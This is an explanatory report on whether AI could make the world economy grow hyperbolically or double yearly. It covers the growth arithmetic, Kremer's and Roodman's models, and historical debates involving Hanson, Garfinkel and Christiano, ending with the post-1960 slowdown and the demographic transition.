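# Hyperbolic growth models of AI-driven output: could the economy double every year, and what would that mean for energy use?

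## Growth rates, doubling times and units of energy

Hyperbolic growth models are equations in which an economy's percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, whereas doublings under exponential growth all take equally long, and output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Researchers have fitted such equations to the long run of human history. They now also apply them to artificial intelligence, because if machines come to do the work of people, an economy can turn its output into more machines, which produce more output, without being limited by the size of the human workforce.

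Some people close to the AI industry now treat a yearly doubling of the economy as a serious prospect. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s" in a widely shared post, which Elon Musk endorsed. The economists Moll and Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), take this to mean growth of 100% a year, though the quotation includes no time interval. Musk was more explicit in December 2025, when he wrote that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, as ForkLog reported. By September 2026, his guess for American growth in 2027 was about 4%, "maybe even more", according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

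Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful version of the claim. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates from US industrial statistics that an economy could double its physical output roughly every year once machines can do every task that production needs. The calculation does not estimate when that might happen.

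Most economists expect much slower growth. They have disagreed with AI insiders for several years, as Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI, but still think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers will produce explosive growth. But they doubt whether the assumptions behind such a model will hold in practice.

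### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, 70 divided by the percentage growth rate is a good approximation. At 3% this correctly gives about 23 years, but at 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of 1, so the table below uses the full formula.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 30 years |
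|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | 2,600 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so an economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade. At 3% a year, the same growth takes about 234 years.

People find it hard to grasp what growth rates imply, so Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer the world will be in, say, 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, the world would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

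Growth equations in the literature usually use a continuous rate *r*, under which a quantity multiplies by e^(*rt*) after *t* years. Doubling in one year requires e^*r* = 2, so *r* = ln 2, or about 0.69. A continuous rate of 69% is therefore equivalent to annual growth of 100%. At 3%, the two conventions differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, but at the growth rates discussed here, confusing them produces significant errors.

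The usual threshold for "explosive growth" comes from Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Davidson sets the threshold at ten times that rate, 30% a year, which means output doubles every two to three years. Davidson notes that Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, and that this would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Annual doubling would be faster still, producing in three years about as much growth as 70 years at 3% (about three doublings).

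The term "explosive growth" describes how fast an economy grows, whatever the shape of its growth curve. An economy that doubles every year for decades is growing explosively, but its growth is exponential. Growth is hyperbolic only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### GDP and physical output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Davidson describes two equivalent ways to calculate gross world product: multiplying the number of people by their average income, or adding up everything people buy, weighted by its value. Physical output is measured in quantities, such as tonnes of steel, numbers of machines or kilowatt-hours of electricity, without regard to prices.

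GDP can rise without factories making more goods, for instance when phones get better. The larger gap for this report occurs when some goods become very cheap, because physical output can then grow faster than GDP.

In a hypothetical economy, people always spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on nursing. Machines double the output of goods every year while the hours of nursing stay the same, so the price of goods relative to an hour of nursing halves every year. After ten years, the factories make 1,024 times as many goods. How much has the economy grown?

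- Measured in money, with the nurse's hourly wage unchanged, it has not grown at all. A thousand times the goods at a thousandth of the price bring in the same revenue as before.
- Valued at the prices of the first year, output has risen about 512-fold.
- By the method US statisticians use for real GDP (GDP corrected for price changes), which updates the prices every year, growth comes to 41% a year, or 32-fold over the decade.

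These answers are all valid, but they weight the same goods and nursing differently, and the weights make a large difference once relative prices have changed by a factor of a thousand. Real GDP growth also depends on the share of spending that goes to goods. If people spent a tenth of their income on manufactured goods instead of half, real GDP would grow by only 7–8% a year even though production of those goods still doubled annually.

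New products add difficulty because a good that did not exist in the first year has no first-year price. The economist Phil Trammell even said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity".

Binder does not convert physical output into GDP, arguing that goods in a fully automated economy would become "exponentially cheap" and upset the prices on which any conversion relies. Binder also considers physical output the better guide to what is at stake, because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on what it sells for. That is a fair reason for choosing the measure, but Moll and Imas are talking about GDP. Their 4–5% and Binder's yearly doubling therefore measure different things, and the gap between them overstates how far the two sides disagree.

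### The production function

Economists describe production with a production function, an equation that gives output from the inputs that go into it. A common form is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), *L* is labour, and *A* is technology, meaning everything that lets the same workers produce more with the same machines. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly output responds to capital; a typical textbook value is one third.

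If capital and labour both double while technology stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^α × 2^(1−α) = 2. Economists call this constant returns to scale. A second factory identical to the first, with an identical staff, should produce as much as the first. It can use the same blueprints, so nobody has to invent the technology again. If technology also improves while capital and labour double, output more than doubles, so there are increasing returns to scale across all three inputs together.

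If the workforce stays fixed and only the number of machines grows, with α at one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by 26%. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in machines, raise output about tenfold. An extra machine then adds only about a hundredth as much output as one did at the start.

Davidson uses laptops as an example. Giving a billion excellent new laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. A second billion would still help somewhat. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because a laptop needs someone to use it and there would be no one left to use more.

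Machines also wear out. Ten times as many machines means ten times as many to replace each year, but with a fixed workforce they produce only a little over twice the output. Eventually all investment goes to replacement, and the capital stock stops growing. In the standard textbook account, the Solow model, lasting growth then has to come from more workers or better technology. This fits Binder's report that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital.

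Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can increase it by reinvesting output, but the human workforce, for practical purposes, is not. Under full automation, machines could do every physical and mental task that production requires, so factories could make workers as well as tools. *K* and *L* in the equation could then double together, and each round of investment would add as much output as the last.

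### Power, energy and current world use

A joule is a unit of energy. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and equals one joule per second. A one-kilowatt (thousand-watt) heater running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. World energy use is measured in larger units, such as the terawatt (a trillion watts) for power and the exajoule (EJ, a billion billion joules) for energy. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one terawatt sustained for a year is about 31.6 EJ, or 8,770 terawatt-hours.

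Headline energy statistics count primary energy, which is energy in the form in which people first extract or capture it. For example, they count the coal that goes into a power station, not the electricity that comes out. The *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), gives the latest official figure for total supply, which was 655 EJ in 2025, up 1.3% from the year before. That averages 20.8 terawatts over the year, or roughly 2,500 watts per person. Oil supplied 194 EJ, coal 179, natural gas 149, renewables 101 and nuclear power 31.

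The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), another widely used source, gives a lower total. It reports that supply passed 600 EJ in 2025, or about 19 terawatts, with fossil fuels providing 86%. That share is some 520 EJ, almost exactly the sum of the IEA's figures for oil, coal and gas. Nearly the whole gap between the two totals is therefore in renewables and nuclear power, probably because the IEA counts more of the wood and other plant matter that people burn. Twenty terawatts is a good round figure, and the difference between the sources does not materially affect any later calculation about doublings.

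Primary-energy totals overstate the useful energy that coal and oil provide, because roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is wasted in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. The IEA puts world electricity generation in 2025 at 32,132 terawatt-hours, an average of only 3.7 terawatts. An economy that ran on solar electricity could do the same work as today's with much less than 20 terawatts of supply. However, nearly all the energy people use on Earth, whether or not it does useful work, ends up as waste heat that the planet must radiate into space.

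Energy use can grow more slowly than output. In 2025, according to the IEA, world GDP grew by 3.1% and energy demand by 1.3%, so energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, fell by nearly 2%. If energy intensity stopped falling, ten doublings of output would raise world energy use from about 20 terawatts to about 20,000 terawatts.

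## What hyperbolic growth is and what could cause it

The standard equation for hyperbolic growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

The left side is the speed at which output *Y* rises, in output per year. On the right, *a* is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and *b* sets how growth changes with the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the percentage growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*, which is easier to interpret.

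If *b* is zero, the growth rate is *a* at every level of output, and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^*b*, so the growth rate rises with output and growth is hyperbolic. If *b* is below zero, output keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. At *b* = −1, for example, the economy adds the same amount every year.

### The time left until infinity

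The date at which the equation reaches infinity follows from the growth rate. Because *g* is proportional to *Y*^*b*, it grows *b* times as fast as output does in percentage terms, at a rate of *b* × *g*. In absolute terms it therefore rises by *bg*² a year. Its reciprocal, 1/*g*, then changes by −*bg*²/*g*² = −*b* a year. So 1/*g* falls by the same amount every year, like a countdown. It starts at 1/*g*₀, where *g*₀ is today's growth rate, and reaches zero (infinitely fast growth) after

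*T* = 1/(*b* × *g*₀) years

Output at time *t*, before *T*, is *Y*₀ × (1 − *t*/*T*)^(−1/*b*). *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives this solution in slightly different notation.

Suppose the economy grows at a continuous rate of 3% today and *b* is 0.5. Then 1/*g* starts at 33.3 and falls by 0.5 a year, so it reaches zero after about 67 years. The first doubling takes *T* × (1 − 2^(−*b*)), or 19.5 years, and each later one takes 0.71 times as long as the one before.

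| Doubling | Starts in year | Growth rate at start | Time it takes | Output at end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 3% | 19.5 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 19.5 | 4.2% | 13.8 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 33.3 | 6% | 9.8 years | 8 |
| 4th | 43.1 | 8.5% | 6.9 years | 16 |
| 5th | 50.0 | 12% | 4.9 years | 32 |
| 6th | 54.9 | 17% | 3.5 years | 64 |
| 7th | 58.3 | 24% | 2.4 years | 128 |
| 8th | 60.8 | 34% | 1.7 years | 256 |
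| 9th | 62.5 | 48% | 1.2 years | 512 |
| 10th | 63.7 | 68% | 10 months | 1,024 |

The acceleration is hard to notice for a long time. After ten years, the growth rate is 3.5%, which could pass for ordinary fluctuation. By the end of the tenth doubling, however, output is about a thousand times its starting level, whereas steady 3% growth would have raised it sevenfold. The infinitely many doublings that remain all fit into the last two years. Each is shorter than the one before by a fixed proportion, so their total duration is finite.

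Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any *b* above zero, however small, leads to infinity at a finite date. But if *b* is small, that date can be very distant. With growth starting at 3%, it is 33 years away if *b* is 1 and more than 3,000 years away if *b* is 0.01. The size of *b* therefore matters as much as its sign for a forecast about this century.

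The phrase "doubling time" can also mislead. An economy growing at 3% would double in 23 years if the rate stayed constant, but in the example it doubles in 19.5 because growth speeds up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an illustrative model of AI software with *b* at 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Output in the model becomes infinite after 16.7 months if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the current growth rate, and after 19 months if it is the time the next doubling will actually take.

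### More people, more ideas

In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate doesn't depend on size. Two colonies of bacteria that each double every hour will still double every hour when combined. For a larger population or economy to grow at a faster percentage rate, as in hyperbolic growth, its members have to help one another grow.

People can share useful ideas with others, whereas a virus particle with a useful mutation cannot pass it to particles on the other side of the world, as Roodman (2020) observes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Economists have built a theory of growth in the distant past on this sharing of ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas about farming raise output, and the extra food feeds more people, who have still more ideas. Davidson illustrates the loop by supposing that every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. A small early population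 might need 3,000 years to come up with a hundred ideas. The larger population that results might need 1,000 years for the next hundred, and later only 300.

The loop speeds up because ideas are nonrival: one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Farmers everywhere can use the same plough design at once, even though each plough can work only one field at a time. Inventing the design costs the same however many farmers copy it.

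Roodman shows the effect with simple arithmetic. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Each generation, it reinvests enough to add one unit to every input for each unit of yearly output. After one generation it has two units of every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation each input gains four units and reaches 6, so output is 6 × 6 = 36. One generation later output is 1,764, having grown by factors of 4, 9 and 49. If technology had stayed at one unit, the economy would have had constant returns to the inputs it could accumulate, and output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The growth rate rises when technology accumulates too, because the economy then has increasing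 returns.

### Kremer's model

That example leaves out land, which people could not accumulate and which limited growth in every farming society. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) added land to the loop and asked whether growth would still accelerate. His model has three parts.

The production function is *Y* = *A* × *P*^β, where *A* is technology and *P* is population. Kremer sets the fixed amount of land to 1, so it doesn't appear in the equation, but its scarcity is why β is below 1. If β is two thirds, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59%, and income per person falls by about a fifth.

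Population follows Thomas Malthus's rule. It grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when income is below it, so it always returns to the size at which income equals that level. Since income per person is *A* × *P*^(β−1), this size is proportional to *A*^(1/(1−β)), which for β = 2/3 is the cube of technology. If technology doubles, the land ends up supporting eight times as many people at the same income per person.

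Technology depends on the number of potential inventors. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and that each invention improves technology by a percentage of its current level. The growth rate of technology is then *c* × *P*, where *c* is research productivity per person and *P* is population.

Because population is proportional to the cube of technology, it grows three times as fast:

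growth rate of *P* = 3*c* × *P*

This is the hyperbolic equation with *b* = 1. Output follows the same path, because income per person does not change.

The increasing returns come from technology. Population has an exponent of two thirds, so adding people alone brings diminishing returns. But technology has an exponent of one, and people produce technology as well as food. Doubling both population and technology multiplies output by 3.2. If each idea helped only the person who had it, doubling the population would still double the number of ideas, but nobody would be better equipped, and growth would not accelerate.

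The assumption about research is generous, since it makes a 1% improvement equally easy at every level of technology. Kremer also tries a less generous version, suggested by the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed absolute amount to technology. That lowers *b* from 1 to two thirds, but growth is still hyperbolic. Diminishing returns to research would cancel the acceleration only if each doubling of technology made the next percentage gain eight times as hard to find, because eight times as many people would by then be looking for it.

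*P* stands for everyone whose ideas can reach one another, so the model is not contradicted by the fact that the most populous countries have not been the richest or most inventive. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. A fair comparison would need societies that had no contact with one another, which Kremer goes on to look for.

The assumption about population is much more fragile. In a fuller version of the model, Kremer lets population take time to respond to income. As technology speeds up, births eventually fail to keep pace, and income per person starts to rise. Above some income, people choose to have fewer children, so population growth falls without famine or any shortage of resources. According to Davidson, this happened in the richer countries from about 1880, when new ideas began to raise incomes instead of population. The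 theory matters for AI because machines that could do research would take the place of the extra people that accelerating growth requires.

### What a prediction of infinity means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop describing the real economy before *T*. Mathematicians call a point like *T* a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that the growth rate of world population instead peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

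The equation breaks down partly because it treats reinvestment as instantaneous, when factories take time to build and inventions take time to spread. Ord shows that if each trip around a feedback loop takes some minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity by any given date, however large the gains per trip, because only a finite number of trips fit in before then. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. The numbers in Roodman's arithmetic example above also become enormous but remain finite in every generation.

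In the worked example, the tenth doubling would require the economy to build a second copy of itself, and get it running, in ten months. If that takes at least a year, the equation has stopped holding by then. But this is only three years before the date when it predicts infinite output, and output has already grown about 500-fold. So the years before a singularity can matter even though output never becomes infinite.

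Other factors that the equation omits could stop hyperbolic growth much earlier. Roodman notes that people may change how they divide output between consumption and investment, and that the flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior is limited. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy's growth accelerated for a long time before the economy collapsed, and output never became infinite. Roodman concludes that the infinities in simpler models are no reason to dismiss all models of accelerating growth.

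This seems right, and exponential models also break down eventually, since nothing can grow at 3% forever. Ord notes that exponential growth often describes the early part of a process that later levels off, and that a hyperbola could do the same. Still, the problem is more serious for a hyperbola, because it predicts infinite output at a specific date. The economist Robert Solow once joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". The equation also doesn't show where growth would level off. The same *a* and *b* would fit an economy that stops growing at ten times its present size and one that stops at a million times, so any estimate of the ceiling has to come from elsewhere.

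### Hyperbolic growth, fast exponential growth and one-time jumps

If the world economy grew 26% in a single year, several times faster than in any recent year, it could be on a hyperbolic path, or it could have moved to a new exponential path of tenfold growth every decade. It could also be partway through a one-time jump, in which a new technology raises output tenfold over ten years and growth then returns to 3%.

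| Years from now | Hyperbolic (*b* = 0.5) | Exponential | One-time jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 160 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | no value (infinity after 8.7 years) | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | no value | 100 | 13 |
| 30 | no value | 1,000 | 18 |

The exponential path and the jump are identical for the first decade, so during that time no one could distinguish them using growth figures alone. After thirty years, they differ by a factor of more than fifty.

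The three differ in their cause. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a separate argument for each. If AI makes labour accumulable and technology improves with investment, there are increasing returns to the accumulable inputs, and growth is hyperbolic. If technology stands still but the economy can build AI workers cheaply, returns are constant, and growth can be very fast but settles at a steady rate. If AI takes over many tasks within a few years, output can surge, though possibly only during those years. Evidence for one of these arguments does not necessarily support the others. For example, a burst of growth while AI spreads would not show that returns are increasing.

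Some growth falls between exponential and hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Only Type II is hyperbolic in the sense used here. In the equation at the start of this section, growth that keeps accelerating is always Type II. Ord argues that this is a quirk of the equation, and that Type I is the normal form of accelerating growth once a feedback loop takes a realistic amount of time. The two types can look alike for many doublings, so the difference matters more for whether modeled output becomes infinite than for whether an economy ever doubles in a year.

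## Whether economic history shows hyperbolic growth

Economic growth has sped up over the long run. Ten thousand years ago, world output took around 3,000 years to double, according to Davidson. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, by Roodman's figures. Researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated all the way between these points, as the hyperbolic equation requires, or jumped once or twice and otherwise stayed fairly steady. Continuous acceleration would be evidence that a feedback loop between people and ideas drove growth in the past, and AI might one day revive that loop.

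### World population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The usual models of animal populations assumed that growth slows as crowding increases. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people might be different, because they can communicate and so cooperate against nature instead of only competing with one another. A larger population could then grow faster. The hyperbolic formula that best fitted their data was

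population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, population doubles each time the number of years left halves, and *b* in the earlier notation is about 1. The formula typically came within 7% of the estimates. The best-fitting date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020).

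The forecast proved badly wrong. For 13 November 2025, a year before the date on which it predicted infinite population, the formula gives 179 billion people, more than twenty times the actual number. Yet its totals had held up well for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and the predicted date, world population was still above the formula's prediction. Growth had already slowed by then. The formula required population to be growing by 3% a year by 1994, but Kremer's figures show that growth fell from 2% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s. A curve fitted to population totals can keep roughly matching them for a generation after growth has stopped accelerating.

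Kremer tested growth rates using population estimates that rise from 125,000 people a million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. If the pace of technological progress had been unrelated to population, the line would have been flat. Excluding the data from before 200 BC barely changed the slope.

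Kremer also argued that random errors in the estimates would tend to hide this pattern, because underestimating the population in one century makes growth into the next look too fast, so low population appears to go with high growth. This is a good answer to random error, but modern observations dominate this kind of regression. Population stayed below a billion until after 1800, so the fitted line predicts growth of less than half a percent for every earlier period, and differences among ancient centuries hardly affect the fit.

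### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer's other test compares societies that could not share ideas. When the last Ice Age ended, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, which started with more people, should have developed more technology by about 1500, when European voyages began to reconnect them.

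The technological ranking matched the theory's prediction exactly. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* puts the Old World first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, according to a passage quoted in Collins's *More people, more ideas*.

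Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. However, larger landmasses also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The test is decent evidence that larger populations develop technology faster, but not that growth within any region was hyperbolic.

### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to world output instead of population. The output data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. A plague leaves fewer people to invent things, so it affects growth for centuries afterwards, but ordinary curve fitting treats each departure from the curve as an isolated error. Roodman's model therefore adds a random shock at every moment and carries its effects forward. Across many runs of the fitted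 model from the same starting point, output exploded by 3000 BC in one simulated history and still had not done so by AD 5000 in others.

The best estimate of *b* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is clearly above zero, so growth is hyperbolic, but well below the value of about 1 that von Foerster and colleagues found. Starting from 2019 output, the model gave a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model also gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

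The projected date depends on the data. When Roodman extended the series back a million years, the median moved to 2041 with one observation per decade after 1950, and to 2060 with one per year. When he used population instead of output, it moved to 2175.

Roodman also tested how well the model predicts each observation from earlier data alone. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, while all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, high and low results would be scattered randomly over time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than expected from earlier history.

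The countdown formula given earlier shows the size of the recent error. A smooth hyperbola with *b* at 0.55 reaches infinity in 2047 only if output grew by about 6.5% in 2019 and more than 8% in 2025. Actual growth in 2025 was 3.1%. Starting the same equation from that rate moves the date to the mid-2080s, so 2047 is a poor forecast even if one accepts the equation.

### A few exponential periods

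The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, cited here from the May 2000 revision), described the same history as mostly a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last, rather than as a hyperbola. In his account, a new way of growing starts as a small part of the old economy, perhaps because it cannot work until the economy reaches a certain size or density. It keeps growing at its own faster rate and eventually makes up most of the economy.

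Hanson fitted two versions to estimates of world output over the last two million years.

| Period | Doubling time, three periods | Doubling time, four periods |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years, from about 4900 BC | 860 years, from about 4700 BC |
| Early industry | (none) | 58 years, from about 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years, from about 2020 | 15 years, from about 1903 |

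Each date marks when that period's type of growth began to account for the largest share of output. In the three-period version, the change from hunting to farming was sharp, but the change to industry was so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020.

Hanson's three-period curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favors Hanson's curve because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three. A better test used only the data up to 1900. In that test, the four-period version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the three-period version, which Hanson preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. The estimates Hanson used show that output grew 37-fold.

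Like the hyperbola, the three-period version that Hanson prefers overpredicts recent growth. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. If the model were right, the world economy would by now be speeding up towards that rate, but it is not.

Even if economic history is a series of separate growth periods rather than a hyperbola, there is no particular reason to think that industry is the last of them. Each period in the three-period version grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if that happened again, the economy would double every one to three weeks. This estimate deserves little confidence because it rests on a handful of past transitions, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human societies.

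### How much the early figures can show

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough case against the view that past economic growth was hyperbolic. Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it.

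The first criticism is that the early data are unreliable. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. The historians McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures Kremer and Roodman both used, admitted to some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output figures add little independent evidence because, for most dates before 1500, Roodman filled in income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population.

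Modest errors can change the conclusion. One database that Roodman used gives a margin of error of ±75% for world population in AD 1. The table below shows how long population took to double on Kremer's figures, and how long it would have taken if the population in AD 1 had been 50% larger.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
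| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

Kremer's figures show growth speeding up after AD 1, but with the larger population estimate, growth slowed down. When Roodman raised or lowered all the early output figures by their margins of error, the projected date of infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that the estimate of total acceleration since 10,000 BC is reliable, but it does not show when the acceleration happened.

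Garfinkel also argued that the pattern depends on the Industrial Revolution. Using population data only up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that *b* lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, as well as values that would mean strongly hyperbolic growth, so the estimate neither shows nor rules out acceleration before 1700.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to the method in an exchange under the post, preferring to compare growth over widely separated periods. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, for instance, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes. So growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. But Christiano accepted that this argument fails if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a large enough margin, and that the data between AD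 1 and 1500 may be too noisy to use.

The last part of the critique is that other curves fit equally well. Garfinkel thought a single transition around the Industrial Revolution was at least as consistent with the evidence as a hyperbola. Foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have had different kinds of economy, and it would be surprising if one equation with a few fixed parameters described them all. Wandering foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. Industrial societies had coal, modern finance and eventually laboratories. Many economists share Garfinkel's view. Davidson notes that most papers on long-run growth explain the modern acceleration by a one-time change in the structure of the economy, such as a shift to production that needs less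 land.

Christiano replied that a theory with separate periods has more adjustable parameters, so it should have to fit much better, and that three exponentials fit the relatively good data after 1500 terribly. The many differences between farming and industry also make a sudden jump harder to explain, because they would all have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, whatever the reason. For example, expensive labour and cheap coal in England may have encouraged the use of machines, which then made organised research worthwhile.

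Archaeology might eventually settle whether growth was hyperbolic or came in separate transitions. Researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population, and in several regions the counts show a surge of growth when intensive farming began. Garfinkel read this as evidence for separate transitions, but thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the data are nearly useless for the question. Christiano trusted the data even less, because people leave different remains when their way of life changes.

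Roodman replied under the same post, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals 1, when any value above zero leads to infinity. That is correct, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 also counts against a value of 1. But Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, possibly all of them in the past. Even Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the accelerating pattern, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)". On this evidence, the continuous hyperbola and the one-time transition are both plausible, and better statistics on the same early figures are unlikely to show which is right.

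### The slowdown since 1960

The data since 1960 are much better, and they do not show hyperbolic growth. A commenter on the post *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from around 6% to around 3.5%. If *b* were 0.55, three doublings would have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19%.

Defenders of hyperbolic growth can point to earlier slowdowns. Davidson notes that growth seems to have slowed in the thousand years after AD 1, perhaps because of Rome's decline, and later picked up again. That slowdown lasted far more years than the recent one, but the equation links growth to the size of the economy, so the fairer measure is how much the economy grew during each slowdown. On Kremer's figures, world population rose by only a little over half between AD 1 and 1000, and income per person hardly changed,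 so the economy did not double even once. The recent three doublings without acceleration are a much larger departure from the hyperbolic pattern.

The most likely cause is the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. Kremer lists several reasons for it. As wages rise, parents give up more income when they spend time raising children, especially as women's earnings rise relative to men's. Parents also choose to spend more on each child's education. The change began in richer countries around 1880 and later spread to most of the world. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman cites.

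This broke the loop because extra output no longer led to more people, and new ideas mostly raised incomes instead. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year for about 150 years. World output growth rose between 1900 and 1960, but Davidson attributes this to poorer countries catching up, an effect that ends once they have caught up.

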